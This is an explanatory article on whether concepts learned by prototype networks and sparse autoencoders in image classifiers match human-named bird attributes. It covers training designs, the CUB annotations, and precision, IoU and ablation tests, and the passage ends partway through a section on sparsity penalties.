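# Prototype networks and sparse autoencoders for explaining image models: do the learned concepts match human-named ones?

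## What it means for a learned visual concept to match a human-named one

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks reach their outputs. It aims to explain an image model's decision in terms a person might use, such as "striped belly" or "hooked beak". Earlier methods highlighted the image regions that influenced a decision. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) observe that this helps locate what a model attends to but gives little insight into what it represents there. A concept here is a direction, vector or unit inside the model that someone proposes as part of an explanation.

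Prototype networks and sparse autoencoders learn concepts without people labelling examples of each one in advance, as some other methods require. People have to work out afterwards what each concept stands for, if anything. Typically, a researcher looks at the images that activate a unit most strongly, sees red wings, and labels the unit "red wing". An explanation that relies on this label can fail in two ways. First, the unit may respond to something other than red wings, so the label lacks correspondence. Correspondence is the degree to which a learned concept is present when, and only when, the human-named concept is present. Second, the classifier may not use the unit, so the explanation lacks faithfulness. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's computation depended on.

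### From a picture to vectors

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into vectors, or embeddings. The older design is the convolutional network, usually represented by the ResNet family. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, list the layer sizes of ResNet-50. A 224 by 224 pixel picture becomes a grid of 28 by 28 cells with 256 numbers in each, later a 14 by 14 grid with 1,024 numbers per cell, and finally a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048. Each of the 49 final cells corresponds to a patch of the picture, and its 2,048 numbers are the embedding of that patch. Global average pooling (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021) then averages these 49 embeddings into a single vector, the embedding of the whole image, from which a last layer computes the class scores.

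The vision transformer produces the same two outputs in a different way. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, divide the picture into equal squares. A picture 224 pixels on each side gives 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear map turns the pixels of each square into a vector (768 numbers in their smallest model), and the network adds a second vector that encodes the square's position. The network also uses one extra vector, the classification token, that doesn't correspond to any square. In later layers, every vector can use information from every other, and the token's final state is the embedding of the image.

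A patch embedding describes more than its patch. A transformer is designed to mix information across the whole image. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a ResNet, too, each cell of the last grid depends on most or all of the image. A vector at the position of a bird's wing can therefore carry information about the bird's head.

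Two vision transformers recur in this research, and they differ mainly in their training. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million image-text pairs. DINOv2, introduced by Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) in *DINOv2*, learned from images alone, without labels, and its embeddings can be used for both whole images and single pixels. Both models are old by the standards of the field, but interpretability researchers still run experiments on them, as Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*.

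### Why single neurons make poor concepts

The simplest candidates for concepts are individual neurons, the single positions in an embedding, but many respond to several unrelated things. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron near the output of several ResNets, cropped them to the part that mattered for the activation, and checked whether the crops fell into two separate groups. One neuron responded to lipstick and boars, and another to hairy dogs and mazes. Other neurons responded mostly to one thing, such as lines or the structure of coral.

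Single neurons in newer models also mix concepts. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that responds to both donuts and carrots. It also notes that concepts can be hard to separate, since "airplane" and "airport" could count as two concepts or as one concept of aviation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes the mixing to constraints on how a network can represent things and to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

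One remedy is to build the classifier out of prototypes, which are learned vectors tied to patches of training images. The model then classifies a new image by how closely its patches resemble the prototypes. The other remedy is to leave a trained model unchanged and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its embeddings. An SAE is a small network that reconstructs each embedding from a few active units, called latents, out of a large set.

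### What people have named

Checking a learned concept against a human-named one requires images labelled for the human-named one. For fine distinctions the standard source is CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* how they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to annotate every picture. Five workers per image clicked on the location of each of 15 body parts and noted whether it was visible, and the dataset keeps the median position. Workers also answered 28 questions about colour, pattern and shape, which break down into 312 yes-or-no attributes. The question about belly colour, for example, has 15 choices.

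The part locations are more reliable than the attribute labels. Only one worker judged each image's attributes, and that worker also rated how certain the judgement was. Wah and colleagues warned that labels for parts and attributes are more prone to error and subjectivity than species names.

Many researchers use a cleaned-up version of the attributes, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) produced by majority vote in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. If more than half the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They kept 112 attributes, identical for all images of a species. Saralajew and colleagues later compared the voted labels with the original ones, image by image, and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Restricting the comparison to the judgements that workers felt surest of raised this to about 84%, so hesitant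 annotators are not the main cause of the disagreement. Some mismatches arise because the part is hidden, such as a bird's legs, some because males and females of a species differ and the vote gives them all the majority's label, and some because the original annotation was wrong.

A detector that labelled each photograph as its annotator did would agree with the voted labels about 82% of the time. To score much higher, a model has to recognise the species and infer attributes that the picture does not show. A correspondence score on CUB therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of the labels it uses. Caltech also warns on the dataset's official page that some CUB images appear in ImageNet. Developers train many encoders on ImageNet, so an encoder's training data may include some of the test images.

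The other common dataset, COCO, contains images of everyday scenes with several objects. It labels objects such as cars and umbrellas but, as Klotz and colleagues note, not attributes, so it suits coarser concepts. Neither dataset labels everything a model might represent, so Rocchi and colleagues treat human labels as a partial reference. They consider a set of concepts suspect if it recovers none of the labels, but a single concept may be real even if it matches no label.

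### Counting the agreement

Suppose that 20 of 100 photographs are labelled "red wing", and that a latent is active on 25 photographs, 15 of which have the label. Precision is the share of the photographs activating the latent that have the label, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the labelled photographs on which the latent is active, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Recall measures the "when" part of the definition of correspondence, and precision measures the "only when" part. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here, and it is low whenever either one is low.

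Plain accuracy would be misleading here. A latent that never fires is correct on 80 of the 100 photographs, even though it detects no red wings and its F1 is zero. F1 can also mislead, because a latent that fires on every photograph scores 0.33 in this example without distinguishing anything. An F1 score therefore needs to be compared with that of an untrained baseline, which is the same method with random weights.

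### Scoring units by overlap with labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the practice of scoring a network's units against human labels. They assembled Broden, a dataset in which people had labelled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly down to the pixel, and tested every unit of a convolutional network against 1,197 of these concepts. For each unit, they kept the strongest 0.5% of its activations, enlarged the map to the size of the image, and laid it over the labelled regions. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If we count images instead of pixels, the red-wing latent above would score 15 out of 30, or 0.50.

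Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, equivalent to an F1 below 0.08, but changing it did not alter the ranking of the networks. They also asked people to judge the labels for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written.

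In the same work, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the space of AlexNet's 256 units, which mixes the units but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Single neurons thus matched human labels far better than arbitrary directions did, which complicates the case against them. A network with the rotation built in classifies exactly as before, so accuracy doesn't show whether a network's units match human concepts.

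As Bau and colleagues acknowledged, a unit that tracks a sensible concept scores badly if Broden, the method's dataset, lacks that concept. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) declined to score their prototype network, ProtoPNet, this way because Broden was made for networks that recognise scenes and objects, and may lack the details that separate one sparrow species from another. They instead based their case for ProtoPNet on the similarity between its reasoning and a person's. Their objection to using Broden was fair, but it left open whether ProtoPNet's prototypes matched anything a birder would name.

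### Two supervised yardsticks

A linear probe tests whether an embedding contains a given piece of information at all. The probe is a linear classifier trained on labeled embeddings to answer a question such as "red wing or not?", without changing the model that produced them. Alain and Bengio, who introduced probes, placed them at many points in a network. When their probes predicted ImageNet classes from ResNet-50, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% in the last block. Klotz and colleagues use probes for single attributes as an upper bound on what latents could achieve. Probes also need a baseline, because even a network with random weights can lower their error. On the simple task of reading handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that such a network cut the error from 8% to 2%.

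A concept bottleneck model (CBM) builds human-named concepts into the classifier. In Koh and colleagues' design, one part of the network scores each attribute from the image, and a second part computes the class from those scores alone. A user can overwrite a wrong attribute and see how the prediction changes. On CUB, their best version misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. It got 3.1% of the attributes wrong, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

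Those results date from 2020 and used the voted labels, and the 2026 audit casts doubt on what they mean. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true per-image attributes, without the images, and the best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. They do not consider this a strict ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and images contain gradations that yes-or-no labels omit. Still, widely used models of this type have reported accuracies above 70%, and the attributes alone cannot account for the difference, so training a unit on the label "curved beak" evidently does not guarantee that it responds to curved beaks.

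### Correspondence and faithfulness come apart

An earlier paper on language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), draws a similar distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness. It argues that an explanation can have either without the other. Correspondence is similar to plausibility but stricter, because it depends on labelled images rather than people's impressions.

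*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) distinguishes between detecting a concept in an image model and measuring its influence on the model's output. One direction in the embedding space is used to detect where a concept appears in a picture, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that concept. Measuring influence requires changing the embedding along a second direction, which the network uses to encode the concept, and observing how the output changes. The crudest test of this kind is ablation, which sets a concept's activation to zero and measures the effect on the prediction. Ablation doesn't require the attribute labels used to calculate precision and recall, which can themselves be calculated without a classifier.

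A concept in a species classifier might be named "red wing". In the ideal case, the concept is active on exactly the photographs where annotators saw a red wing, so the name is right. Ablating the concept also lowers the score for "red-winged blackbird", so it is right to say that the classifier used it.

A learned concept can match a human-named one perfectly and still play no part in the classifier's decision. For example, an encoder may detect a blackbird's red wing patch while the classifier gives that concept no weight and identifies the bird by the shape of its beak. Ablating the concept would then leave the classification unchanged. The explanation "a red-winged blackbird, because of the red wing" would sound right to a birder but would be false as an account of the decision. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this objection to Network Dissection,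 since a unit's overlap with a labelled region does not show whether removing the unit would affect the network.

A concept can also drive a prediction without matching its name. Suppose the classifier relies heavily on a concept named "striped wing" that actually responds to the head, because the species with striped wings in the training data share a distinctive head. Ablating the concept would have a large effect even though the striped wing did not drive the prediction. Saralajew and colleagues found this problem in practice. When they computed each concept score from a small patch of the image and trained on the voted labels, scores for body, wing and tail attributes relied on the head. They argue that this also undermines users' corrections. When a user looks at the wing and overwrites the score, the classifier uses the new score as evidence about the species.

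Finally, a concept can fail on both counts. Suppose the few images that activate a concept most strongly happen to show white throats, so somebody names it "white throat". Over the whole dataset, though, it is active on twigs, pale sky and dark bills, and ablating it changes no predictions. It would still look as good as the first "red wing" on a page that shows only those strongest images.

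## Building a network that classifies by prototypical parts

A name given to a unit after training, like the "white throat" above, may describe something the classifier never uses. Researchers designed prototype networks to avoid this problem. The comparisons that a user sees are also steps in the network's decision. Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), and most later designs change only some of its steps.

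### From patches to class scores

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of a standard image network such as ResNet-34 and adds two more layers. For each photograph, the added layers output a 7 by 7 grid of patch vectors, each containing 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave every class ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000 across the 200 bird species in CUB.

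For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to all 49 patch vectors, by subtracting the vectors number by number and adding up the squared differences. It then converts each distance into a similarity score:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. The score is highest at a distance of zero and approaches zero as the distance grows. The 49 scores form the prototype's similarity map. The network keeps only the largest, so a prototype counts as present if a single patch anywhere in the picture resembles it, and additional matching patches don't add to the score.

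Suppose a network has only two prototypes, one for the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and one for the head of the similar Brewer's sparrow. It is given a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, and ε is 0.0001. If the patch closest to the first prototype is at a squared distance of 0.02, the score is log(1.02 / 0.0201), or about 3.93. If the patch closest to the second is at a squared distance of 0.31, the score is log(1.31 / 0.3101), or about 1.44. An exact match would score 9.21.

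The last layer turns these similarities into class scores. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class:

clay-coloured sparrow: 1 × 3.93 − 0.5 × 1.44 ≈ 3.21

Brewer's sparrow: 1 × 1.44 − 0.5 × 3.93 ≈ −0.52

The softmax function, the usual way of converting class scores into probabilities, gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 98% here. In the full network, each class score is the sum of 2,000 such terms, and a user can see how much each one contributes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker gets 6.499 points for similarity to a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 for similarity to a prototypical wing.

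### Training in three stages

The first stage trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, while the last layer keeps its initial weights. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, has three terms:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

Cross-entropy penalises wrong classifications, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the other two terms. With n training images, patch vectors z and prototypes p, those terms are:

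Clst = (1/n) Σ (over images) of the smallest ‖z − p‖², for p in the image's own class

Sep = −(1/n) Σ (over images) of the smallest ‖z − p‖², for p in any other class

The cluster cost, Clst, falls when each training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation cost, Sep, falls when every patch of the image is far from the prototypes of other classes. The sparrow photograph would contribute 0.02 to the Clst average and −0.31 to the Sep average.

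Both formulas affect how well the prototypes correspond to human-named concepts. The cluster cost takes a minimum over prototypes as well as patches, so one close pair per image satisfies it, and the other nine prototypes of that class need not be close to any patch. The separation cost penalises a prototype that also matches other species. Chen and colleagues wanted this because it favours parts that are characteristic of one class. But people name attributes that many species share, such as a yellow belly, and a prototype that responded to every yellow belly would be penalised.

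The second training stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same class. A prototype may not correspond to any picture before projection, but afterwards it is the vector of a real patch, so a user can look at the photograph it came from.

Moving the prototypes could change the network's predictions, so Chen and colleagues proved a bound on how much the class scores can change. The bound assumes that projection moves each prototype only slightly compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch, that this patch remains the nearest, and that the cross-class weights are zero. The correct class then loses at most m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) points, and no other class gains more than that, where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far a prototype may move. With ten prototypes per class, the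 bound is between 6.9 and 8.1 points. The theorem therefore covers only predictions in which the winning class leads by at least twice the bound, or about 14 to 16 points depending on δ.

Neither projection nor the theorem ensures that the patch shows one nameable thing. A patch of wing has a colour, a pattern of bars and a feather texture, and there may be a twig behind it. Its vector combines all of these with information from elsewhere in the image, so a new patch can lie close to it because of any of them. To display the patch, Chen and colleagues enlarge the similarity map to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of its values. This assumes that a grid cell describes the pixels beneath it, an assumption that later tests have challenged.

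The third stage refits only the last layer. A penalty on the size of the cross-class weights pushes them from −0.5 towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a clay-coloured sparrow because it does not look like a Brewer's sparrow". If the negative weights in the example were zero and the positive ones stayed at 1, the two class scores would be 3.93 and 1.44. The prediction would be the same, with a probability of about 92%.

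No term in any of the three stages refers to a human-named concept. Training uses the species labels and, in the main experiments, the bounding boxes supplied with CUB to crop each photograph to the bird. Any match between a prototype and a named concept such as "hooked beak" is a by-product of learning to tell species apart. Chen and colleagues inspected the patches closest to each prototype and found that they generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Prototypes whose nearest patches came from several classes usually showed background, and they could prune these automatically. These observations rest on their own reading of the patches.

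### Four changes to the design

ProtoPNet has separate prototypes for every class, so it needs one for the yellow feathers of the prothonotary warbler and another for those of Wilson's warbler, and the separation cost pushes each away from the other species. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, replaced the 2,000 prototypes with a shared pool of 202. In their design, ProtoPool, each class has up to ten slots, and each slot holds a set of probabilities over the pool. During training, Gumbel-softmax drives each slot towards a single prototype, and a penalty discourages two slots of one class from using the same one. Projection then draws on patches from all the classes that share a prototype. A broad attribute such as "yellow feathers" can therefore have a single prototype, although no term in the loss specifically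 encourages this.

ProtoPool also changes the score. Under ProtoPNet's rule, a prototype that matches every patch of a plain background scores as highly as one that matches only a barred wing. Rymarczyk and colleagues instead use focal similarity, the maximum of the similarity map minus its average. In their example of a black-and-white striped wing, the maximum is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, so the score is 5.58. A prototype with a similarity of 6.10 everywhere would score zero. The change favours prototypes that respond to small regions, which is necessary for matching a body part but doesn't determine which part.

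Another way to reduce the number of prototypes is to check for them in sequence. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) placed one prototype at each branching point of a decision tree, called ProtoTree. An image goes right with probability exp(−d), where d is the distance (not squared) between the prototype and the nearest patch, and left otherwise. The sparrow photograph would go right with probability 0.87 at the first of the two prototypes above and 0.57 at the second. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the weight of the leaf at its end, and each leaf holds a learned distribution over species. The pruned tree for CUB has about 200 prototypes, and an image passes through eight of them on average.

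ProtoTree needs only species labels and a plain cross-entropy loss, and projects the prototypes once, after training. Its explanations can use the absence of a feature as evidence. Nauta and colleagues describe a path to the scarlet tanager that requires a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a path might consist only of absences. "No red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings" is true of a sparrow, but also of many other birds.

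According to *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), TesNet's designers had two objections to ProtoPNet: measuring distance to a point assumes that patches spread around each prototype in a simple bell-shaped cloud, and nothing forces different prototypes to represent different things. TesNet (2021) instead gives each class a set of directions at right angles to one another, called basis concepts. It scores a patch by the length of its vector's projection onto a direction. Additional loss terms keep the subspaces of different classes apart and group patches around the directions.

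Keeping a class's prototypes at right angles to each other prevents them from being copies, but it doesn't make them nameable. When Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's units, the rotation preserved all right angles, but most of the matches with human-named concepts disappeared.

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues addressed the mismatch with human perception most directly in *PIP-Net*. They illustrate the problem with cartoon pictures in which children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. Earlier prototype networks train images of the same class to share prototypes, so a network could learn one prototype for both the sun and the dog and still classify every picture correctly. Class labels cannot expose this error because both objects indicate the same class.

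PIP-Net uses each channel of its last convolutional layer as a prototype instead of learning separate prototype vectors. When the encoder is the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, each patch embedding has 768 numbers, one per channel. A softmax makes the numbers at each grid position add up to 1, which pushes every patch towards a single channel. A channel's highest value anywhere in the image measures how strongly that prototype is present. The last layer, whose weights are mostly zero and never negative, computes each class score as a weighted sum of these values. An image that contains no relevant prototype gets scores near zero for all classes, so a user can treat it as unfamiliar.

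Before this network learns any classes, it trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image. The alignment loss is −log(z′ · z″), averaged over patches, where z′ and z″ are the channel values of one patch in the two copies. If the network assigns the patch entirely to the same channel in both copies, the product is 1 and the loss is 0. If it splits the patch evenly between the same two channels in both, the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A second term penalizes channels that don't appear in a batch of images, because otherwise the network could assign every patch to a single channel. The network keeps using the alignment loss while it learns to classify.

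Nauta and colleagues brought human judgement into PIP-Net by choosing alterations that leave a picture looking the same to a person. On CUB, the network uses 495 prototypes, about four of which count towards the predicted class in a typical image. It also scored higher than its predecessors on purity, which measures whether a prototype's best-matching patches show the same annotated body part. Some of its prototypes may be nameable without being parts, and Nauta and colleagues suggest "anything bright blue", "human skin" and "tree leaves" as examples.

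### Designs that aim at human concepts

More recent designs try to bring prototypes closer to the terms people use. Most of them still learn without concept labels.

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from shape and texture, because a user who sees a matching red wing cannot otherwise tell whether its colour or its shape produced the match. The network has two branches. One scores shape and texture from a greyscale copy of the photograph. The other scores colour from a copy shrunk to the size of the patch grid, and it processes each cell separately, so it can use only the cell's overall colour. The network multiplies the two scores at each position. If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.18, and the explanation can attribute the low result to colour.

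In the colour branch, the score for a wing cell contains almost no information about the head, unlike in most of the other designs. The other branch separates visual properties less cleanly. Greyscale preserves brightness, so the difference between a white throat and a black one remains visible, and shape and texture stay mixed.

LucidPPN also ties the prototypes of each class to a fixed list of parts, so that the first prototype might always be a head and the second a belly. The part outlines come from PDiscoNet, a separate network that discovers recurring regions using only class labels, so people don't have to name or outline any parts. Pach and colleagues measured accuracy on birds, cars, dogs and flowers and found that colour mattered little for recognising car models. In their user study, participants identified the correct answer more accurately with LucidPPN's explanations than with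 PIP-Net's.

*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCMNet, a part-prototypical concept mining network that replaces fixed patches with larger regions of variable shape. It first learns a small number of part regions that recur across images, using an extended version of PDiscoNet's training. It then clusters each part's embeddings separately for each class and takes each cluster's centre as a concept. On CUB this produces 2,954 concepts, or about 15 per species. A sparse last layer receives the similarities between a new image's parts and these centres. It also receives a vector computed from everything outside the part regions, so some of the evidence for a class can bypass the concepts.

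PCMNet is also trained with only class labels. Alehdaghi and colleagues tested it mainly by deleting concepts. On CUB, removing the concept with the largest weighted contribution caused a drop of 55 points, compared with 5 for PIP-Net on ConvNeXt. After five deletions, the drops were 90 points for PCMNet and 93 for PIP-Net. Alehdaghi and colleagues describe the drop as lost confidence in one place and lost accuracy in another. The result suggests that PCMNet relies mostly on one concept, while PIP-Net relies on several. This is evidence about faithfulness, meaning whether the network uses the concepts in its decisions, and not about whether they match human-named ones.

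They also measured sparseness, accuracy when a rectangle hides up to 30% of the image, stability across subsets of the data, and consistency. Consistency here means that images of one class activate similar concepts, whereas other researchers use the word for agreement with annotated body parts. None of these measures compares a concept with a human label. They explain a decision about a Dodge Durango by its "lofty fenders" and "shiny metal grille", but those names come from looking at the highlighted regions.

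Carretero, Angulo and colleagues simplify the training instead in *OPAL* (August 2026). They argue that earlier networks train toward a moving target, since the prototypes and the embeddings change at the same time. OPAL fixes the prototypes in advance. Each class has five channels of its own, 1,000 in total for CUB, and each prototype is the axis of one channel. A softmax makes the channels compete at every grid position, and the network keeps each channel's highest value and scales the resulting vector to length 1. The score for a class is the negative distance from this vector to the class's anchor, a fixed vector with equal values in the class's five channels and zeros elsewhere.

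Similarity to the anchor is highest when the evidence is spread evenly over all five channels. If the same total strength is concentrated in one channel, the similarity is only 1/√5, or 45%, as high. The only training loss is cross-entropy on the class labels, and there is no projection onto training patches. The explanation shows where each channel peaked.

Carretero and colleagues measured accuracy on five datasets of similar-looking categories. On CUB, they also measured how consistently each prototype lands on one annotated part and how well this survives added noise. They devised a score for how much prototypes crowd together, which is 0% when a class's five prototypes all peak in different grid cells and 100% when they share one. It averaged 1.7% on CUB, compared with 77.3% without the softmax. A low score doesn't guarantee that the prototypes cover different parts, because two of them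 could peak in neighbouring cells on the same wing. When they doubled the number of prototypes to ten per class, a few settled on uninformative regions or on the background.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) adds concept labels to prototype networks. It addresses a weakness of concept bottleneck models, which show a user the prediction "has stripes" but not what the model treats as stripes. The model cuts the image into parts with a segmentation network, compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, and assigns it the concepts of the most similar prototypes. It then predicts the class from these yes-or-no concepts alone. Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the nearest real image part.

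The resulting table pairs a picture of each prototype with a list of named concepts. "Red" then means "looks like this picture or that one", and a person can check whether the pictures are red. Someone who finds a wrong entry can delete the prototype or correct its concepts. To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on pairs of coloured digits after mislabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised accuracy on correctly labelled images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

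The model blanks out everything outside a part before comparing it, so a prediction about a wing could not rely on the head. On CUB, though, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole image as one part and learned 350 prototypes from ResNet-18 embeddings. Balanced accuracy on the concepts, which gives equal weight to present and absent ones, was 90.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Since there were 350 prototypes for 200 species, many of them may simply represent a species with its usual attributes. The table would then show that a pictured bird has a striped wing, but not that the wing produced the prediction.

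### Accuracy across the designs

Published accuracies on CUB depend heavily on the encoder, so the table also gives the accuracy without prototypes where the same source or a closely matched one reports it. The TesNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool figures come from Rymarczyk and colleagues, and the LucidPPN figure comes from Carretero and colleagues.

| Design | Labels used in training | Encoder | Accuracy | Without prototypes |
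|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | species | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| TesNet | species | ResNet-34 | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| ProtoTree | species | ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist | 82.2% | – |
| ProtoPool | species | ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist | 85.5% | – |
| PIP-Net | species | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| LucidPPN | species, plus part outlines from PDiscoNet | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 81.5% | 84.2% |
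| PCMNet | species | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 81.2% or 83.2% |
| OPAL | species | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Prototype-Grounded Concept Model | species and attributes | ResNet-18 | 63.4% | 64.5% |

The two figures in PCMNet's last column come from different tables in the same paper. Prototype classifiers score at most about three points below the plain encoder in these comparisons, and several designs score slightly above it. Small gaps between designs mean little when the encoders differ. For example, OPAL leads ProtoPool by 0.1 points, but OPAL uses a ConvNeXt trained on general photographs, while ProtoPool uses a ResNet pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife pictures.

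## Training a sparse autoencoder on an image encoder

Training a sparse autoencoder requires only the embeddings from a trained image encoder. It needs no labels, not even the species names that prototype networks use.

### Rebuilding an embedding

Klotz and colleagues give the standard equations. The SAE has an encoder of its own, which turns an embedding x into a list of activations z, one for each latent. A decoder then turns z into the reconstruction x̂:

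z = σ(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b is a learned vector that both steps share. The function σ sets negative values to zero and, in some versions, many positive ones too. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is its direction in the embedding space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Apart from b, the reconstruction is a sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training reduces a loss with two terms:

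loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second grows with the number or strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, x = (2, 2, 1), and the SAE has six latents. To keep the arithmetic short, let b be zero and use each latent's direction as its encoder weights, although real SAEs usually learn the two separately. To get each latent's value before σ, we multiply its direction by x, number by number, and add the products. Here σ keeps the two largest values.

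| Latent | Direction | Before σ | After σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.68, 2.24, 1), which leaves a remainder of (0.32, −0.24, 0) with a squared length of 0.16. Any explanation that uses only the latents omits whatever this remainder encodes. Switching on latent 3 at 0.4 would remove the error, but then three latents would be active instead of two. The loss does not depend on whether latent 1 stands for anything a person would name.

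### Which layer, and which vectors

The SAE needs a layer whose embeddings differ from image to image. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), SAEs with 24,576 latents reconstructed a vision transformer's classification token after five different blocks. After block 3, an average of 16 active latents per image explained 99.98% of the variance, but only about 17 latents (0.07%) were ever active, so nearly the same ones fired on every image. After block 11, 14.1% were ever active. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a layer's embeddings almost perfectly while finding very little to separate in them. Researchers usually choose one of the last layers.

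Researchers also choose whether to train the SAE on embeddings of whole images or of their patches. A whole-image SAE gives each latent one activation per image, which is easy to compare with an image-level label such as "red wing" but doesn't show where in the image the evidence lies. To locate it, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) introduced PatchSAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*. They trained it on the vectors for every image patch and the classification token, taken from the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers, and gave it 49,152 latents.

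A latent's activations on the squares form a 14 by 14 map that a user can lay over the photograph. To get a single number for the image, Lim and colleagues count the squares on which the activation exceeds a small threshold. By that count, a latent that responds weakly to a wide stretch of sky outranks one that responds strongly to a small red wing patch. They looked at the images that activated each latent most and found a latent that responded to the printed word "MILK". Many latents that fired rarely and weakly showed no recognisable theme.

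Patches are harder to reconstruct than the classification token. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, an SAE explained 94.7% of the variance for patches and 99.3% for the classification token. Maps of where a latent is active can also mislead, because a patch's vector contains information from the rest of the image. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and found "Elsewhere" concepts. One of these is active across a photograph of a rabbit except on the rabbit, and it becomes inactive when they mask the rabbit. A user who saw only the map would conclude that the latent detects background.

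Their DINOv2 model also has four registers, extra vectors that, like the classification token, belong to no patch. Hundreds of latents were active only on registers and seemed to track properties of the whole scene, such as lighting and motion blur. An SAE trained on patches alone would miss these. Training on the special vectors alone also works poorly. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), such SAEs produced reconstructions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

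### How to keep most latents silent

The oldest rule is an L1 penalty, where S(z) is the sum of the activations. In the worked example with λ = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the first three activations are 2.4, 0.6 and 0. The penalty sets latent 3 to zero, but it also shrinks the two useful activations by 0.4 each, and the squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.48.

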